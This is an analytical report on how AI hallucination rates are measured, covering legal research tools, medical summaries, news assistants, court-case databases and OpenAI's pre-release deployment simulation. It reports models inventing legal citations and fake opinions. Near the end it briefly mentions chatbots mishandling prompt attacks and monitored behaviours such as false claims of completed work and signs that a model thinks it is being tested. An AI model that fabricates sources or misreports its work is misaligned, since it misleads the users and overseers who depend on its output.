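The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the Stanford results predate both Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. In April 2026, however, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in *United States v. Farris*, according to beSpacific's *Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). In October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the person who wrote filings in another federal case admitted using unchecked claims from one of Westlaw's AI tools. *Farris* shows that errors still happen, but neither case shows how often.

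*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the testing company Vals AI, used questions closer to ordinary legal work. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 research questions typical of private practice, along with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

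Vals also gave the questions to lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. The lawyers scored lower than every AI product on accuracy, source quality and presentation. Some of the difference may come from the grading, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers and could lose points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. Even so, the comparison matters to anyone choosing between an AI tool and a colleague working without AI, because the colleague also makes mistakes.

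The Vals results do not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one large company took part and then kept its scores private. A company has more reason to withdraw after a bad result than after a good one, so the published scores may be better than those of legal products in general. Vals also did not test research for court filings, where the best-known failures have occurred.

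*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and LexisNexis tools on identifying which US states have a particular law, a task both companies advertise. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with correct answers taken from a survey that government lawyers spend six months compiling each year. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found.

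Neither percentage is a hallucination rate, since a tool that overlooks a law has not necessarily invented anything. The test also had weaknesses that may have lowered the commercial tools' scores. The researchers had built a competing system, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent false alarms, they found that 135 of 181 were real laws that the government lawyers had missed, and they raised its score to 92%. They did not correct the other tools' scores in the same way.

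That correction probably would not have improved Westlaw's result much. In a sample of three questions, only 5 of its 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be real laws. If the same proportion held for all 596 apparent false alarms, its accuracy would rise by about 4 points. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context they gave the other tools. But a customer would face the same limit, so it is reasonable to include it in a test of the product.

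### A claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* defines a hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". That definition is broad, but the advertised rates covered only errors counted as critical or severe. A summary could contain many wrong details without affecting either rate, depending on how the company defined those terms.

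In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. His office had concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces paid no money, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, but it accepted stricter rules for its future marketing. It agreed to describe its products' performance accurately and to make sure that hospital staff know how far they can rely on the products.

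Pieces said that Paxton's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. Paxton declared in the release that Pieces had made deceptive claims, whereas in the settlement the state alleged only that the claims "may have violated" its consumer protection law. The phrase "likely inaccurate" is a judgment about the advertised number, not a measured error rate. The case shows that regulators will challenge such figures, but it is weak evidence of how often the software made mistakes.

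A hospital could hardly have checked the figure on its own. If the rate referred to summaries, reviewers would have to compare about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with the patients' records, and find no severe errors, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contained one. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries for such a check, having announced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of those would have contained a severe error.

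### AI assistants on news questions

The largest outside audit covers news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" They collected the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them.

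The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions not in its source. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The share rose to 81% when the EBU included lesser issues.

Only some of these issues are hallucinations. The most common problem was sourcing, with significant issues in 31% of answers, which included giving no sources. Missing context was a significant issue in 14% of answers, and it can mislead readers even when every statement is true. The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, which included misquotation.

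That 20% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI found major factual errors, using production prompts with browsing on. ChatGPT's free version presumably still ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions and graders were different and the 20% covers four assistants, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's figure was too low. Much of the apparent gap between 45% and developers' published rates may come from problems that developers do not count.

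Gemini also raised the average. It had significant issues in 76% of answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

The wording of the prompts may have raised the number of sourcing problems. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical segment from the station as fact and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. The error could damage the station's reputation, but an assistant free to choose any source might have picked a better one.

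The rate of significant issues also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing issues, the rate was 48% for answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 9% for answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall result by several points.

The EBU can compare two rounds only for the BBC, which had run a similar test a few months earlier. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which is still high. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% of questions in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the international one. A figure from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

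### Questions about a reporter's documents

Reporters also use AI to search documents they have already collected. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, about half of them news articles and most of the rest legal papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, from very broad to very specific, and gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 of the documents to work from.

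Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents in its answers. With so few answers, the overall rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would do at least this well about 7% of the time by chance. One researcher graded all the answers, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional.

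The kinds of error support this view more strongly than the 30% rate does. The tools seldom got names or numbers wrong. More often they presented one senator's opinion as fact, or described an intended audience that the article did not mention. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience supply no documents, so they could not reveal such errors. A reporter could choose the model with the best score on either test and still print a politician's accusation as established fact.

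### Which claims an outsider could check

Some of the sellers' claims were easy for a customer or researcher to test, while others depended on information that only the company had.

| Claim | What an outsider would need | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis: linked citations are 100% hallucination-free | A subscription | Yes, by opening the links, if the claim means only that the documents exist |
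| Casetext: CoCounsel does not make up facts | A subscription and one clear counterexample | Yes, though Magesh and colleagues did not test CoCounsel |
| Thomson Reuters: hallucinations fall to nearly zero | Access to the product and a set of legal questions | Yes, after the company provided access |
| Thomson Reuters: about 90% accuracy in customers' use | Customers' real questions and the company's grading rules | No |
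| Pieces: fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Patients' records, a definition of "severe" and a very large review | No |

The absolute promises were the easiest to disprove, because one bad answer is enough. Outsiders could not check the two claims that come closest to a field rate. They can't check OpenAI's production figures either, because the prompts are private. An auditor who writes new questions can show that a product fails on them, but not that the company's figure for its own customers is wrong.

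Thomson Reuters could have its 90% figure checked without publishing its customers' questions. In 2024 Dahn proposed that the company and the Stanford team form a group to develop shared benchmarks. If the company gave such a group a random sample of real questions with client details removed, outside lawyers could grade Westlaw's answers under both the narrow and broad definitions. They could then run the 202 Stanford questions on the same version of the product and see how much of the difference in results came from the choice of questions.

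## The view that incident counts reflect users and courts more than models

People who hold this view attribute most of the rise in recorded court cases to changes in how people use and check AI drafts and in how courts look for errors, and little of it to the models' own error rates. The timing supports this view. Courts recorded few cases while the free version of ChatGPT ran on a model that invented about a quarter of its legal citations, and many more after that rate had fallen to a few percent.

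### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case shows how much these incidents depend on people. Lawyers at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman had to answer a motion to dismiss a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the firm's lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

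In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'". He punished the lawyers for the original error, for failing to check their filing, and for defending it afterwards.

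ChatGPT made the error, but the lawyers could have caught it by looking up the six cases. If Avianca's lawyers and the court had not looked for the cases either, there would have been no ruling to record.

### What the database includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he was teaching a class about the limits of language models in law when he realized there was little data on hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

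Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough. He makes an exception for some rulings in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

Some of the earliest entries are doubtful as evidence about models. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges wrote that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities and had "perhaps" used a program such as ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester rests on a report in a legal magazine, and Charlotin is unsure whether the court issued a formal decision. In Brazil, the electoral court fined a lawyer for bad faith because he filed a fable he had written with ChatGPT, which may have produced exactly what he asked for.

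*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a similar British collection, has the same difficulty. It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026. He had expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by then and writes that he "was proved wrong".

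### How fast the count has grown

Charlotin's total was 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). His own page listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal AI vendor, reported 2,184 in October, and Robert reported 2,334 on November 23. The last column of the table is calculated from the totals.

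| Period | Total at start | Total at end | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to December 16, 2025 | 149 | 690 | 87 |
| December 16, 2025 to May 17, 2026 | 690 | 1,455 | 153 |
| May 17 to November 23, 2026 | 1,455 | 2,334 | 141 |

A running total of cases rises even when new cases become rarer. Quarterly counts are more informative, and they fell in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth through November 23. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which counts against the view that models matter little.

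Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If both sets of figures cover the whole database, Charlotin has since found about 230 older rulings, which raised the total for those years by a third. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's present count.

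The fourth quarter's count would need to grow much more. At its pace up to November 23, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's figure. Charlotin has also had the least time to find rulings from that quarter.

### Who files the errors and which tools they use

About 60% of the American entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries and 587 involving lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found a similar split, with 160 entries involving self-represented people (58%) and 114 involving lawyers (42%). In Britain, 64% of Lee's entries involve self-represented people and 18% involve lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

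The split alone doesn't show that people without lawyers make more of these errors per filing, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Lee says explicitly that his figures do not establish comparative rates of error. People without lawyers may well have a higher rate, since many can't afford the databases that lawyers use to check citations.

The same problem affects comparisons between law firms. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the firms in the 114 lawyers' cases and found that 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff and cheaper subscriptions. But she also says that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would be common in any list of lawyers' mistakes.

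A rate for each model is even harder to calculate, because courts often don't name the tool. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, and a handful involved research tools from Westlaw or LexisNexis. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reported that chatbots were the most common source of hallucinated material.

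ChatGPT accounts for 18 cases, or 53% of those with a named tool. That share would be good compared with its rivals if 80% of lawyers who draft with AI used ChatGPT, but bad if 30% did. Pfefferkorn's count also combines every version of ChatGPT, and the versions differ greatly in how often they invent cases.

### The Princeton experiment

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, three Princeton researchers tested this directly (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). They collected real filings in which courts had found hallucinations and wrote prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees. It includes details of her income, family and lawsuit, and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

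The team gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the team checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the name and the reference number belonged to different cases. For example, one citation gave the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the reference number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count wrong descriptions of real cases, so the results are a lower limit on total errors.

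The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers calculated that a gap this large between those last two models would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which readers have more trouble recognizing as real or fake.

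In OpenAI's tests on production prompts, the fast version of GPT-5 beat GPT-4o. But when the task was to draft a legal filing, GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o model. The models and conditions are not quite the same, but a lawyer who relied on OpenAI's results could have chosen the worse drafting tool.

Web access may account for some of the difference. OpenAI's production figures come from models with browsing on, as in ChatGPT, while Liu and colleagues do not say whether their models could search the web. They list the models by the dated version names that OpenAI gives developers, which suggests that they sent the prompts through the API. Models there generally search only if the developer turns search on.

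If the models could not search, the experiment probably overstates how often a ChatGPT user would have received an invented case in late 2025. Browsing reduced GPT-5.1's errors on OpenAI's prompts, and it might help more with case citations, since a search can often confirm that a case exists. A lack of search would matter less for the GPT-3.5 result, because most people who used that model in ChatGPT had no web search either.

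The choice of prompts may also have raised the rates. Every prompt came from a filing in which an AI tool had already failed, so topics on which models invent cases may be overrepresented. This makes the 6.57% a poor estimate for legal drafting in general. The comparison between models is more reliable because all eight received the same prompts.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a later summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. GPT-5.1 is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has released several generations since. Stanford researchers found that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% therefore shows that progress can reverse for a while, but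 it is weak evidence about the models lawyers use now.

### From invented citations to faulty documents

A judge who finds one invented case will usually treat the whole filing as tainted, so the share of documents with at least one matters more than the share of citations. The calculation for the 20-claim reports applies here too. If the model invents each citation with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with *c* citations contains at least one invented case is

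1 − (1 − *p*)ᶜ.

Liu and colleagues plot each model's average number of citations but don't list the values. Eight models and 92 prompts make 736 documents, so 8,000 citations come to about 11 per document. The middle column of the table uses that average, and the other two columns are for a shorter and a longer document.

| Model | Invented citations | 5 citations | 11 citations | 20 citations |
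|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 76% | 96% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 29% | 53% | 74% |

At 11 citations, more than half of GPT-5.1's drafts would contain an invented case. Asking for more citations raises that share even with the same model. If a lawyer using the mid-2024 model asked for 20 citations instead of 11, the share of drafts with an invented case would rise from 13% to 22%.

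The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. A model with little knowledge of an area of law may produce several fake cases in one document and none in the next. ChatGPT produced at least six for *Mata*. At the extreme, if every citation in a faulty document were fake and all other documents were clean, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's drafts would be faulty. The true figure is presumably between that and 53%.

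### Why cases rose as the models improved

Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of the 712 rulings known in December 2025 dated from that year. That is roughly 640 rulings in 2025, about 18 times the average of 35 a year in 2023 and 2024.

Over the same period, the models became less likely to produce a faulty draft. By the calculation above, a draft with 11 citations had a 96% chance of containing an invented case with GPT-3.5 and 53% with GPT-5.1. Recorded cases still grew 18-fold, so the combined effect of the other factors must have grown about 33-fold. Those factors are the number of AI-assisted filings, the share of errors that people missed and the share that courts recorded. Using the mid-2024 model's 13% instead of GPT-5.1's 53% raises the figure to over 130-fold.

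These numbers are rough because courts rule weeks or months after a filing, not everyone used the free default model, and Charlotin may have missed more of the early rulings because he started in 2025. Still, only a very large undercount of the early rulings would change the direction of the result. If the models' error rate had been the main influence on the counts, they should have been highest in 2023 and early 2024.

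Increased use of AI is the obvious explanation for much of the growth in incident counts. Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry survey that Hicks cites. In another survey, the share of law firms' summer associates who said they used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. But that share started so high that it had little room to grow, and neither survey measures how many filings people drafted with AI.

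The people using the tools changed too. Liu and colleagues found that the share of cases involving self-represented litigants had risen every year. Some of these litigants did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, and a person without a subscription may have to pay up to $100 for one search of a commercial database. If self-represented litigants make up a growing share of AI users, more errors will go uncaught even if they and lawyers check as carefully as before.

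### Clio's estimate of one case in 41,000

Clio, which sells software to law firms, has used the same records to argue that hallucinations are very rare in court. Its products include AI research tools that it presents as safer than general chatbots. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000, or 0.002%. The 40 million cases contain about 200 million separate filings, so the share of filings is even smaller.

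Clio notes that the 955 cases include only hallucinations that someone caught, and that the 40 million include every case, whether or not anyone used AI. For both reasons, the true rate for AI-assisted filings is higher than Clio's figure. Clio calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare" as a percentage of total filings, which is true but does little to help a lawyer decide whether to trust a draft from ChatGPT.

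Clio's article also includes an anecdote about a failure that would never be counted, because the court had no reason to write a ruling about it. A lawyer noticed invented citations in an opposing lawyer's brief and told him privately so that he could correct it. He threatened to seek sanctions against her if she was making it up, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations fixed.

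Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also notes that the known cases, then 719, could be considered a tiny fraction of American litigation. It suggests that the number would probably still be relatively small if it included cases that courts had missed. But it adds that the undetected cases are the dangerous ones, because nobody has corrected them.

To estimate the rate among AI-assisted filings, one has to guess two numbers. The first is the share of all filings that someone drafted with AI and that cite cases. Many court filings are routine forms with no citations, so this share could be small even if most lawyers use AI. The second is the share of failures that end up in a database such as Charlotin's. Then

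failure rate = 955 ÷ (200 million × AI share × recorded share).

The table gives the results for nine pairs of guesses. It treats each recorded case as one faulty filing.

| Filings drafted with AI that cite cases | If 10% of failures are recorded | If 1% are recorded | If 0.1% are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all filings (40 million) | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 42 |
| 5% of all filings (10 million) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
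| 1% of all filings (2 million) | 1 in 210 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2 |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, even though all the figures come from the same 955 cases. Some pairs of guesses are hard to believe. A rate of 1 in 2 would mean that people filed AI drafts almost without checking them, and a rate of 1 in 4,200 would require both very wide use of AI and courts that record a tenth of all failures. But even the guesses in between give rates ranging from what a law firm would happily accept to what it would reject.

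Even a reliable failure rate would not show how good the models were. Suppose that 1 in 100 AI-assisted filings contained an invented case. That could happen if 53% of drafts had been faulty, as in the calculation for GPT-5.1, and people had fixed about 98% of the faulty ones before filing. It could also happen if only 13% had been faulty and people had fixed about 92% of them.

### Whether judges are looking harder

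Rising counts may partly reflect better detection. Judges and lawyers now know that fake citations exist, and courts have given lawyers more reason to look for them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 over a brief with hallucinated citations. According to Clio, the court refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side should have caught the errors. By June 2026, several courts had admonished lawyers for failing to report an opponent's fake citations, according to an *ABA Journal* article reposted by Currier (2026).

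Checking citations has become easier too. Charlotin has built a program that looks for hallucinated references, the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking citations against court records, and Liu and colleagues have created a dataset for testing such programs.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth. If people were simply getting better at identifying cases, it asks, why have they not found many more from 2023 and 2024? This is a good reply to the suggestion that Charlotin's searches have improved, because old rulings remain available and he could find them now. It is a weaker reply to the suggestion that judges look harder. A judge who overlooked a fake citation in 2024 wrote nothing about it, so there is no ruling for anyone to find.

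To measure the effect of better detection, a researcher could draw random samples of briefs filed in the same courts in 2024 and 2026, look up every citation, and calculate what share of the fake ones the judges had mentioned. If that share had tripled, better detection would account for a threefold rise in recorded cases.

Courts recorded fewer cases each quarter in 2026. If greater scrutiny meant that judges and opponents caught a larger share of fake citations than in 2025, the number of faulty filings must have fallen faster than the number of recorded cases. That holds only if courts kept writing about the fakes they found. Judges tired of the subject might have started to strike faulty briefs without a written ruling, or in state rulings that never reach a database.

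### What the counts can show about models

A single confirmed incident proves that a tool can fail in a particular way. *Mata* showed that ChatGPT could invent opinions and then produce fake copies of them when challenged, and no benchmark of short factual questions would have revealed the second failure. Court records also help identify which errors cause trouble, though they overrepresent invented cases relative to real ones that a model has described wrongly.

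The counts can't rank models or reliably show whether models are improving. They rose steeply from 2023 to 2025, even as the free models became much less likely to invent a case than GPT-3.5 had been. Charlotin attributes the decline in 2026 to better models and tools, and he may be right. He also told Robert that he does not think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

His data could help test that explanation, because each entry lists who filed the document and what kind of hallucination it contained. If better models caused the decline, entries should have fallen for both lawyers and people representing themselves, since both groups use the same chatbots. If lawyers became more careful, most of the drop should be in their entries. If the decline only reflects a delay in finding rulings, the third-quarter figures should rise toward the first-quarter ones over the coming months.

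## Whether tests made before release can forecast error rates after it

Court records appear months after people start using a model, so a forecast made before release has to come from tests. But the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience differ from what people ask ChatGPT to do, such as rewrite an email or explain a symptom.

Developers can correct for the mismatch by weighting test results to reflect real use, or they can test on real conversations. OpenAI has tested on real conversations on a large scale and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Many of the forecasts were close, but none covered ordinary factual errors.

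### Weighting test results by real use

Suppose a test has only two kinds of question, about rare facts and about common ones. Let *w* be the share of real questions that concern rare facts, *r* a model's error rate on rare facts and *c* its error rate on common ones. The expected error rate in use is then

*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *c*.

The table applies this formula to two models, using invented numbers.

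| | Share of test | Share of real use | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 80% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Common facts | 20% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| Overall, as tested | | | 33% | 26% |
| Overall, weighted by real use | | | 8.5% | 10.2% |

Model B does better on the test, but Model A would make fewer errors for users, who mostly ask about common facts. Both models would have a far lower error rate in use than on the test.

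The correction works only if the test questions in each category resemble the real ones. Users might ask about common facts in long, muddled messages that contain false assumptions, while the test has one clear sentence per question. If Model A gets 15% of the muddled questions wrong instead of 5%, its error rate in use is 17.5%, about twice the weighted forecast. Splitting the categories more finely helps only if the test contains some muddled questions, because reweighting can't account for a kind of question the test lacks.

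### A benchmark and a field test in Korean finance

A benchmark and a field test of the same kind of product are rarely available together. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, reports both for chatbots that answer questions from Korean financial documents.

In the field test, assessors read 2,265 answers from a working financial service and flagged 960 as errors. Many of these were not hallucinations, because the assessors also flagged answers that relied on outdated documents or needed trimming. The team inspected 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224 of them, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 flagged answers gives about 495 hallucinations, so the estimated rate is

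960 × (224 ÷ 434) ÷ 2,265 = 21.9%.

This calculation assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the 960. Cho and colleagues don't explain how they chose which answers to inspect. If they chose at random, the estimate could be off by about 2 percentage points either way by chance. If they began with the most suspicious answers, the true rate could be much lower. The true rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers contained a hallucination, and 33% if all of them did.

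The estimate also holds only if the assessors missed no hallucinations in the 1,305 answers they passed. If 5% of those answers contained one, the rate would be about 25%. The questions may not have been typical either. Cho and colleagues call the exercise an internal field test, and in some of the flagged answers the chatbot mishandled prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick it into ignoring its instructions. Ordinary bank customers presumably make few of those.

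Scores on the benchmark can't be compared directly with the 21.9%, because they measure how well models spot hallucinations in other models' answers. The researchers planted an error in exactly half of the benchmark's 808 dialogues, mostly by having GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash alter a few words of a correct answer.

However, the team had the same two models answer the 404 benchmark questions that came with correct answers. GPT-4o failed on 53% of them and Gemini on 17%. But Cho and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination when the documents contain the answer, and 186 of GPT-4o's 214 failures were such refusals. Excluding such refusals, GPT-4o hallucinated on 7% of the questions and Gemini on 16%, which reverses the ranking. None of these four figures would have been a reliable forecast for the working service, whose model Cho and colleagues do not name.

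The errors were also of different kinds. The table shows how they divide in each setting.

| Type of error | Planted in the benchmark (404) | Made by GPT-4o and Gemini on benchmark questions (282) | Confirmed in the field test (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or the earlier conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Adds details the documents don't support | 19% | 5% | 37% |
| Doesn't address the question | 19% | 1% | 9% |
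| Gives an answer the documents don't contain | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Refuses although the documents contain the answer | 13% | 67% | 5% |

The researchers chose the benchmark's mix of errors so that there would be enough of each type to test detectors on all of them. They describe the result as a stress test, not a copy of any real service. They also supplied a passage with the answer in about 90% of the dialogues, whereas a working chatbot has to find that passage itself. Failed searches probably help explain why answers without evidence made up 29% of the field errors but only 10% of the planted ones.

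Weighting the benchmark by the mix of errors in the field makes little difference to at least one result. GPT-5 spotted about 78% of the planted errors, or about 76% if each type is weighted by its share of the field errors. Unsupported details, which GPT-5 was worse at spotting, were more common in the field, but so were answers without evidence, which it was better at spotting.

Differences within a type could matter more. Of the planted answers that didn't address the question, GPT-5 detected 82% of those written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini. GPT-4o's answers tended to be off topic, while Gemini's gave a nearby fact from the same document, such as the date a rule took effect instead of the date monitoring began. A bank that knew only how common this type of error was could not tell whether to expect a detection rate near 82% or near 41%.

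### Grading conversations that people really had

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used real questions instead. They selected 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023. They graded all 800 answers by hand and found hallucinations in 251, or 31.4%. They named the dataset AuthenHallu.

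This is close to a field rate, but for models that few people use now. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo together account for about 10 of the 400.

The definition of hallucination was also broad. In 85 of the 251 cases, the answer conflicted with the user's request rather than with the facts. For example, someone asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamines are. Few users would call that a hallucination. Counting only answers that conflicted with known facts lowers the rate to 19.6%.

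The rate also varied by topic, from 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates to 17% for business emails and zero for jokes. A service that people use mainly for emails would therefore have a much lower rate than one for homework, even with the same model.

Ren and colleagues left out groups of conversations that mostly involved writing code or stories, because graders can't easily judge those objectively. This step and the related sorting reduced the pool from about 48,000 conversations to 25,600. The hallucination rate for the whole pool would be about 21% if the excluded conversations had a rate of 10%, and about 40% if they had a rate of 50%. Within each topic, the team also chose the most typical conversations instead of a random sample.

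Grading real conversations is hard even for people. Three annotators graded the first 200 conversations separately and reached only moderate agreement on which answers contained a hallucination. One of them graded the other 200 alone.

The prompts are still useful even though the models are old, because a developer can give them to a new model and grade its answers. This is the basic idea behind OpenAI's method.

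### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduced a way to preview a model's behavior on recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full method:

1. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
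2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Another model grades each reply for the known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the team compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

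The team used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It removed identifying information and included only conversations with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests that came through other companies' software. The results therefore don't cover many of the professional uses where hallucinations do the most damage, such as legal research tools built on OpenAI's models.

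The team tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include false claims about completed work and signs that the model thinks someone is testing it.

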